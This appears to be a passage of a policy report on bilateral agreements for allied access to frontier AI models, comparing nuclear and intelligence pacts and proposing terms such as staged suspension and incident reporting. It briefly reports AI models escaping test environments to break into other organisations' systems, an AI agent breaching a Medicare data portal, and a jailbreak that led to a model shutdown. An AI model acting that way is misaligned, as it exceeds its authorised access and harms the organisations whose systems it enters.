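An exit clause can have an effect even if it is rarely used. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, covers international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and finds exit clauses more often in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that need unanimity. The paper's explanation is that weaker members want a way out in case the others outvote them, and that the possibility of exit restrains the stronger members even if nobody leaves. That reasoning works poorly for a country that buys reactors from the United States, because ending the agreement would mainly hurt the buyer.

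Investment treaties protect the dependent side better from this problem. Pohl (2013), in *Temporal Validity of International Investment Agreements*, surveyed 2,061 bilateral investment treaties for the OECD and found that almost all specify how long they last. Many also have a survival clause, which protects existing investments for ten to twenty years after a government ends the treaty. Huikuri and Shim (2025), in *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*, note that the treaties vary in how long a state stays bound after it decides to leave. American nuclear agreements normally do not protect the owner of an existing reactor in this way.

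### What seven cases cannot show

The seven cases are not a random sample. They include several famous quarrels and leave out most American nuclear partners, which have traded for decades without a cut-off. "Usually" and "nearly always" in the four claims apply only to these cases and don't estimate how often suppliers withdraw access in general.

The United States is the main supplier in all the cases, so it is hard to separate how suppliers behave in general from how the United States behaves. The slow reversals happened in large part because Congress can override a President's promise, and a supplier with a different constitution might behave differently. Other suppliers appear only briefly. France stopped fuelling Tarapur in 1995, and in 2025 Britain reportedly withheld intelligence on suspected drug boats from the United States. The cases also influenced one another. India's nuclear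 test led Congress to pass the 1978 law, which set the terms later offered to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so the nuclear cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

Because the intelligence record is partly secret, agencies may have cut one another off more often than outsiders know, and the public cases may be the most bitter. The two AI withdrawals are only months old, so it is too early to say whether restored access will last.

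The research on treaty exit can't fill these gaps. Koremenos drew on agreements that governments had registered with the United Nations, and Helfer counted exits only from treaties with many members. Neither study covers secret pacts or non-binding memoranda.

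## Which terms could work for frontier models

Governments wrote the older pacts for reactor fuel, intercepted messages and fighter aircraft. Which terms can carry over depends on how frontier models differ from these. Anyone who holds a model's weights can easily copy them without removing the original. IAEA inspectors can check a country's uranium accounts by weighing the material, but nobody can count the copies of a file.

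With hosted access, the partner bears the risk because the company can stop access at once. The partner cannot build up a reserve, as India does with reactor fuel, because it cannot store answers to questions it has not yet asked.

Models also age quickly. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. A Section 123 agreement takes about 400 days on average to enter into force.

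Finally, the supplier is a private company, so Washington can promise an ally that it will not block sales but cannot guarantee that the company will sell. The US government could not get the terms it wanted even for itself. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the Pentagon sought a contract letting it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the administration eventually ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models.

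### The nuclear comparison and its critics

Many writers have proposed nuclear-style institutions for AI, and many others think the comparison misleads. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) was an early example of the second view. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case, with three objections:

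- AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important use of nuclear fission is in weapons, and nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy.
- AI has no input that governments can lock away like enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them to China in large numbers, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.
- A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position. The value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so a slightly weaker model is still worth having.

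The article concludes that the non-proliferation system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. It argues that standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization are better models.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, disputes the point about inputs. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield concedes that the argument depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* also describes the suppliers' group as a useful parallel for AI exports.

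Another reply is that a comparison can teach something even where the two things differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many take concepts from that field, or warnings about what will fail, and neither use requires the technologies to be alike. Learning that a successful nuclear rule would not work for AI is also useful.

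The three objections apply most strongly to plans for keeping advanced AI away from most of the world. An access agreement only requires the supplier to have something that the partner wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. The best hosted models meet that condition for a while. A supplier can clearly withhold access, since one company cut off every user of two models in one evening in June 2026. But Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models trail closed ones by about three months in some abilities and by more than six months in general. The supplier's bargaining power from any one model lasts about that long, and partners will not accept conditions as strict as those in nuclear agreements in exchange for access to it.

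The lack of a clear danger line is harder to get round. Inspectors know what weapons-grade uranium is, but AI has no obvious equivalent, as Hatz and a co-author point out in a summary of their work on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. They suggest "if-then commitments", in which the parties agree in advance which test results will trigger which restrictions. An access agreement needs something similar, because otherwise the supplier alone decides when a model is too dangerous to share.

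### Nine terms, three forms of access

The table gives separate judgements on nine terms for each form of access. These are based on how the terms worked in the earlier cases and how the technology works, because no government has yet tried most of the terms on a model.

| Term | Hosted access | Evaluation access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework agreement plus licence | Workable, with a standing approval for listed users | Workable, with one approval for the testing body | Workable, with a licence for each model |
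| 90-day review by Congress | For the framework only | For the framework only | For the framework, with short notice of each transfer |
| Use limits checked by logs or audit | Strong, since the company has the logs | Strong | Weak, since the partner has the logs |
| Outside inspection | Useful mainly at the company | Useful for the tester's security | Necessary, but could miss a hidden copy |
| Consent to retransfer | Workable for accounts, impractical for most answers | Workable, if governments may share findings | Essential and very hard to check |
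| Consent to alteration | Workable for fine-tuning, partly for distillation | Workable, if given in advance | A promise that nobody can check |
| Right of return | Little to return | Deletion after the test | Unworkable |
| Supply assurance | Partial | A minimum testing period | Less important after delivery |
| Staged suspension | Strong | Testers should keep access | Possible only for updates and support |

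### Granting access

A Section 123 agreement sets the terms once, and exports are then licensed separately. A licence for hosted access could cover a list of organisations and a class of models, so that a hospital in Leeds would not need a new licence for every release. Washington has already done something close to this. Herrera and Nolan report that some weeks before the June cut-off, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that would get Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly the South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, and the additions damaged trust before Fable 5 launched.

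That dispute was partly about who could add new organisations. Two governments could settle this in one paragraph of their agreement. The partner state would vet each new organisation and take responsibility for it, and the supplier state would have perhaps ten working days to object. If it didn't, the organisation would be approved.

*Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (Sofi, 2026) proposes a similar structure for giving Australia and Britain access to US government supercomputers. The governments would approve agreed defence priorities in advance and review exploratory work case by case, and Congress would get notice of the largest allocations. Sofi would add monitoring of use, a ban on transfers to third parties and termination clauses, all standard in defence agreements. The Energy Department owns the supercomputers and so could deliver what it promised, an advantage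 that an agreement on models would lack.

The class of models would be harder to agree on than the list of users, because American officials identify "covered frontier models" by a classified method. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August White House meeting where officials tried to clear up the confusion with leading AI companies. A partner government would need a briefing at least as good before it could sign. If the method has to stay secret, the two governments could share it under existing rules for protecting military secrets.

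One standing approval for a named testing body would be enough for evaluation access. Each transfer of weights should need its own licence, as a missile sale does, because the supplier can refuse only before the transfer.

The 90-day congressional review suits the framework but would be too slow for a single model. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's latest model of its type for 84 days, so a review that began on its launch day would have ended after its successor came out, even if Congress had taken no recess. The delay is worth accepting for the framework because a partner can rely more on a text that Congress has examined than on one that a Commerce Secretary can rewrite alone.

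### Checking how a partner uses a model

When a company hosts its model, it already has the logs, but they are hard to interpret. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, studied the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question any defender would ask (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A log shows what someone typed but gives little evidence of why. So an agreement should limit who has access and ban actions that a log can show, such as attacking a network the user doesn't own. A rule that depended on the user's intentions would be much harder to enforce.

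Logs also contain the partner's secrets. A defence ministry might accept automatic filters that flag only suspicious conversations if cleared staff in its own country review the flagged conversations first and send the supplier state a summary. The United States would have to trust those reviewers, though no more than its agencies already trust British intelligence officers.

The use limit for testers is simple, since they may only test the model. They will also want some privacy, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model to pass the test. When a partner holds the weights, the supplier sees only the logs that the partner chooses to share.

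A partner with hosted access has nothing on its territory to inspect, so outside inspectors would be more useful at the company. There they could check that it is not copying the partner's data or secretly giving it a worse model, the two abuses that Abecassis and colleagues fear. These inspections would mainly protect the customer from the supplier, whereas nuclear inspections protect the world from the customer.

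Inspection of weights would resemble nuclear inspection more closely, with visits to the data centre and a register of every authorised copy, much like the annual count of American nuclear documents in NATO. Belfield describes one technical aid, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A missing or late reply suggests that a chip is doing undeclared work, without revealing what the work is. The method is meant to detect large secret training runs, so it would not reveal that an official had copied the weights to a disk.

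### Passing on, altering and returning

Requiring consent to *retransfer* works well for hosted accounts. The company can refuse to let an approved bank share its login with a subsidiary in a third country, and cut off that account if the bank shares it anyway. Applying the rule to the model's answers would do harm. If a Danish energy company used Mythos to find a flaw in software that power stations everywhere run, it ought to tell the software's maker at once, without waiting for an American official. Requiring consent only for sharing working attack code makes more sense.

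Testers need a similar exception. Under the 2024 memorandum between the British and American testing bodies, a developer's contract could stop the two bodies from sharing findings. A binding agreement could let the governments' right to exchange serious findings override such contracts, while leaving commercial details under the developer's control.

When an agreement covers model weights, the most important promise is that the recipient will not pass them on without the supplier's consent. It is also the least reliable, because a single leak is enough to defeat it and cannot be reversed.

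*Alteration* covers fine-tuning and distillation. In fine-tuning, a user trains an existing model further, for example on Norwegian medical records. The company can supervise this on its own servers and refuse a request that would weaken the safeguards. Distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first model's answers, is harder to control because the company can only suspect it from an unusual volume of questions. The nuclear condition on copies suggests a rule that would extend the agreement's restrictions to any model that someone in the partner state distilled without permission.

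That rule would need a lower limit. A university that uses a few thousand answers to train a small program to sort library records is no threat to Anthropic, and AI-written text is now so common that almost any new training data will contain some. A sensible clause would require prior consent only for deliberately training a general-purpose model on a large volume of answers. It would also oblige the partner state to act against companies that break the rule, because Anthropic cannot easily do so abroad.

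Advance consent, which Japan received for reprocessing nuclear fuel, would suit both testers and language projects. Testers often need to remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do without them, and asking permission each time would use up the few days they have with it. If the supplier hands over the weights, consent is little more than a formality, because the supplier cannot see what the recipient changes.

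The *right of return* is the nuclear term that carries over worst. After hosted access ends, the partner has no model to give back, but the company may still hold the partner's data and any version the partner fine-tuned, so it is the partner who needs this right. Testers can delete a prototype and certify that they have done so, which is reasonable when they want to be invited again. But a government that has broken an agreement could certify that it had deleted the weights while keeping a copy. The clause would still make continued use unlawful, which would matter to some companies and allied governments, and the copy would lose value as newer models appeared.

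### Assurances and suspension

Allied governments want an assurance of supply more than any other term. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected the issue to be discussed only informally at the July summit in Ankara, since the US government decides which allies may use the most capable models. The 1963 US promise to fuel India's Tarapur station shows the danger of promising too much. A promise to supply AI would be even harder to keep because the US government does not own the models.

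Washington could realistically promise not to obstruct sales to approved organisations except through an agreed procedure. It could also promise equal treatment, so that an approved British bank would lose access to a model only if comparable American banks did too. Equal treatment would have mattered on 26 June, when the Commerce Department restored access for more than 100 American organisations while allies were still waiting. The AI company could promise in its contracts to keep a model running for a year after replacing it.

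India's fuel reserve has a few possible counterparts. The easiest to grant is guaranteed access to an older model, since Anthropic's older models kept working throughout the June cut-off. A partner can also keep contracts with two developers, which helps unless Washington restricts both. The most ambitious is escrow, where a trusted third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it to the partner after an unjustified cut-off. Escrow creates all the security problems of sharing weights, so Washington would probably refuse it for the strongest models but might consider it for a year-old model.

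Testers need guaranteed time with a model before its release, preferably while the American testers are working. If AISI had been guaranteed ten working days alongside CAISI, it would not have been shut out in September. The guarantee would have to bind both the developer and the White House, because either can withhold a model.

Staged suspension suits hosted access better than it suits any of the older technologies. An AI company can block one type of request, restrict one group of users or send risky questions to a weaker model, whereas an air force cannot switch off one dangerous feature of an exported fighter. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it sent blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A government that can act in small steps has less reason to start with a full suspension. During a suspension, testers should keep their access because they can help find out whether the danger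 is real. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new Fable 5 safeguards, and according to Anthropic they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

### Safety duties on both sides

The public terms of the AI partnerships so far require little of the partner on safety and even less of the supplier. A binding agreement should set safety duties for both, partly because a supplier can hardly demand safety measures from an ally that its own companies don't take.

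A shared security standard is the clearest example of a term that could work. Belfield cites a five-level scale for protecting model weights from the research organisation RAND, and no company had reached the third level in 2024. At that level a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but not the best state hackers. If an American developer were still below the third level, requiring the fourth from a data centre in Oslo would do little to protect the weights, because thieves could steal them in California. The two governments could set one minimum for both countries, as the United States and Canada did for intelligence in 1953, and raise it on a fixed schedule.

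*Reporting incidents* matters just as much to the partner, because a supplier's model can cause harm abroad. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia belongs to the Five Eyes and has an exemption from American arms licences, but neither entitled it to be told of the breach.

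Two American states have set incident-reporting deadlines that could serve as a benchmark for access agreements. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 New York will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53 has allowed 15 days since January 2026. A $1 million fine would be small for Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion this year.

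Neither deadline would have given Britain any warning in June. Amazon's chief executive raised the jailbreak with the Treasury Secretary on Thursday 11 June. From then, New York's deadline would have fallen on Sunday, two days after the models went offline, and California's on 26 June, when Commerce was already restoring access for American organisations. California's definition of a critical incident also centres on actual harm, loss of control and models that deceive their developers, so the Amazon jailbreak, which hurt nobody, would probably not have counted. Both laws require reports to state officials but not to foreign governments.

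An agreement could adopt New York's 72-hour reporting deadline as the maximum and require a first notice within 24 hours if an attack is under way. Developers would report to both governments at the same time. The partner state would have the same duty to report, and would tell the supplier if one of the partner's firms had misused a model or found a serious jailbreak. A separate clause would have to cover the governments' own actions, because an order from Commerce cut off access to the models in June.

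*Sharing test results* is the least demanding duty, but two laboratories can compare results only if they measure the same thing in the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* for listing obligations such as evaluations, audits and comparable reports without stating the prerequisites they rest on. A bilateral agreement could easily repeat this mistake. The parties should establish common tests first, and the duty to act on the results should begin once both sides trust them.

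### The September accord as a starting point

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the two-page accord, described in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), companies that train frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

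The promise about breaking into systems was a response to real events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. The accord creates no legal duties, though he described it as morally binding. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

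The accord is useful to a partner state because it lists what the companies say they can do, which makes it hard for them to call the same duties impossible in a treaty. Its weakness is that the auditor reports to the company's own board, and Mascellino's account mentions no right for any government to read the findings. Adding a sentence that requires the auditor to send a summary to both countries' testing bodies would make the accord much more valuable to an ally.

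### What law would bind the developers

An agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom would create duties for the two governments. To make Anthropic admit British testers or report an incident to the British government, the United States would have to impose those duties in its own law. It has several tools for doing so, some stronger than others.

Commerce could attach conditions to export licences without a new statute. That works only where the law requires a licence, and whether hosted models need one is still disputed. Herrera and Nolan also raise a free-speech problem, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech in some cases. A lawsuit by a single company could bring down a pact that rested on export licences.

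Washington could also write the duties into government contracts. Companies that want federal business would comply, but the duties would lapse for any company that stopped selling to the government, as Anthropic largely did this year.

State law already binds developers, but no state can make commitments to a foreign country on behalf of the United States. State AI laws may also not last. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House legislative proposal that would override them.

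An act of Congress is the only secure route. It would have to protect both the partner and the supplier, two aims that usually come up in separate debates. It would protect the partner by authorising access agreements and forbidding Commerce to cut off an approved partner's users except through the agreed steps. It would protect the supplier by requiring developers above a set size to give the named testing bodies time with each new model, report incidents to both governments and meet the security standard. Congress would also have to pay for the American half of the work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to legislate on incident reporting and give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

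The companies would not necessarily resist a law. Anthropic has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and OpenAI has published its own federal blueprint. Just Security explains why Commerce might welcome a law too. Without broader safety rules, the department may have only private, one-off orders to use. Resistance is more likely to come from the administration, which prefers voluntary measures, and from members of Congress who would rather not limit a President's power in an emergency.

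A partner state has some bargaining power of its own. Britain could make pre-release testing a condition of selling frontier models in its market. But a developer might then withhold its models from Britain, and Washington has threatened tariffs over milder measures, so the condition is better used as a threat in negotiations than imposed.

### An illustration: 12 June 2026 under a staged suspension clause

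Suppose that in early 2026 the United States and Britain had a binding agreement with the following clause. The text is invented, and its deadlines are plausible guesses.

- **Stage one, 24 hours.** The government that suspects a dangerous flaw gives its evidence to the company, to CAISI and to a duty officer in the partner state. The company investigates and may block the technique.
- **Stage two, up to seven days.** The government may order the company to send one type of request, such as those about software security, to an older model.
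- **Stage three, up to 14 days.** The government may stop the whole model for the partner's users if the two testing bodies rate the flaw as severe. It must treat its own comparable users in the same way.
- **Emergency.** The government may go straight to stage three if it finds in writing that severe harm is imminent. It must give reasons within 24 hours, and the order lapses after 14 days unless it renews it.

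The table compares the real events with the imagined ones, on the assumption that Commerce would have passed along Amazon's report at 8 p.m. on Thursday. London is five hours ahead of Washington.

| Washington time | What happened | Under the imagined clause |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon shares its report with officials | Anthropic, CAISI and the London duty officer get the report at 8 p.m.; stage one begins |
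| Friday, early hours | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw the model | The same argument, with the evidence in everyone's hands |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | Officials telephone: 90 minutes to take both models down | Anthropic shows the testers that weaker models find the same flaws |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter requires a licence for every foreign person | Stage one has under three hours left |
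| Friday, 8 p.m. | Anthropic prepares to switch off | Stage two begins; security questions go to an older model |
| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go dark | Fable 5 still answers other questions |
| Sunday 14 June | Anthropic's engineers are in Washington | British testers join them |
| Tuesday 16 June | Talks end in an impasse | The testing bodies rate the flaw; a low rating rules out stage three |

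The British government would have gained most from the duty officer. It was 3 a.m. on Saturday in London when users lost access. Under the clause, officials there would have had the report about 26 hours earlier, and AISI could have begun work with a head start because it had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch (Anthropic).

Dated written evidence would also have settled a dispute over when the government first raised its concerns with Anthropic. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that the warning came without any earlier sign that the government saw a security threat. Each account favors the side that gave it.

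Under such terms, the President could still have declared an emergency on Friday afternoon and gone straight to a full stop. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive at Trump's direction, so a clause that bound only the Commerce Department would have been useless. After an emergency stop, Britain would have had reasons by Saturday evening and an end date, but no access in the meantime.

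The clause would also have done little about officials' wider grievances. They were unhappy with the growing list of Mythos users, and the National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. If the jailbreak was partly an opportunity to take action they already wanted, a procedure for judging jailbreaks would not have satisfied them.

Even with a British exemption, Anthropic would have had to switch Fable 5 off for the public, because it could not tell which users were British. A partner that wants to protect access for its citizens as well as its listed organisations has to accept identity checks, which many citizens would dislike.

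The staged approach creates a risk for the supplier. If the Amazon researchers had found a universal jailbreak, stage one would have given attackers 24 hours with one of the most capable hacking tools available. The emergency route exists for that case, but a government can abuse it by calling every case an emergency. The duty to give reasons and the automatic end date limit this abuse but don't prevent it. The actual controls lasted 18 days, so under the clause Commerce would have had to renew them once and explain to an ally why a flaw that weaker models shared was still an emergency after two weeks.

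### A bilateral pact against the alternatives

Some allies would rather stop depending on American models. Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized AI powers, such as European countries, Canada and South Korea, pool their computing power, researchers and data to build a frontier model. They compare this with buying closed models, adopting open ones and backing national champions, and find that only the joint project would provide competitive models and protect against losing access, at a bearable cost. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

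The project would be expensive. By the plan's projections, the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, and the project would have to keep spending to keep up. Its members would still need American models until it succeeded. Its chips would mostly be American designs, so Washington would keep some hold over it. But the plan would strengthen the allies' position in negotiations even before it produced a model, as French fuel strengthened India's.

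Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Taking part in the project would protect allies better than any clause in an agreement. But Washington has little reason to offer this while American companies lead without help, and it would have to bring several rival companies into one project.

A multilateral agency could do some things that a bilateral pact cannot. In Belfield's version, an international AI agency would check that countries regulate their developers, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. It would send neutral inspectors, and every country would face the same terms, so none could bargain for a looser deal as Saudi Arabia did. Hatz's review lists the usual doubts: software is hard to monitor, AI moves faster than international institutions, and governments disagree on the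 risks. Belfield expects the work to take years or even decades.

A bilateral pact is quicker and can start with the few terms that already fit, mainly for hosted access and testing. Its main weakness is that each ally negotiates alone with a much stronger supplier and may later find that a neighbour got better terms. The allies could reduce that risk by agreeing on a common text before any of them signs, including a clause that automatically gives each ally any better terms another receives. The clause in the Emirates' nuclear agreement only entitled them to ask for better terms.
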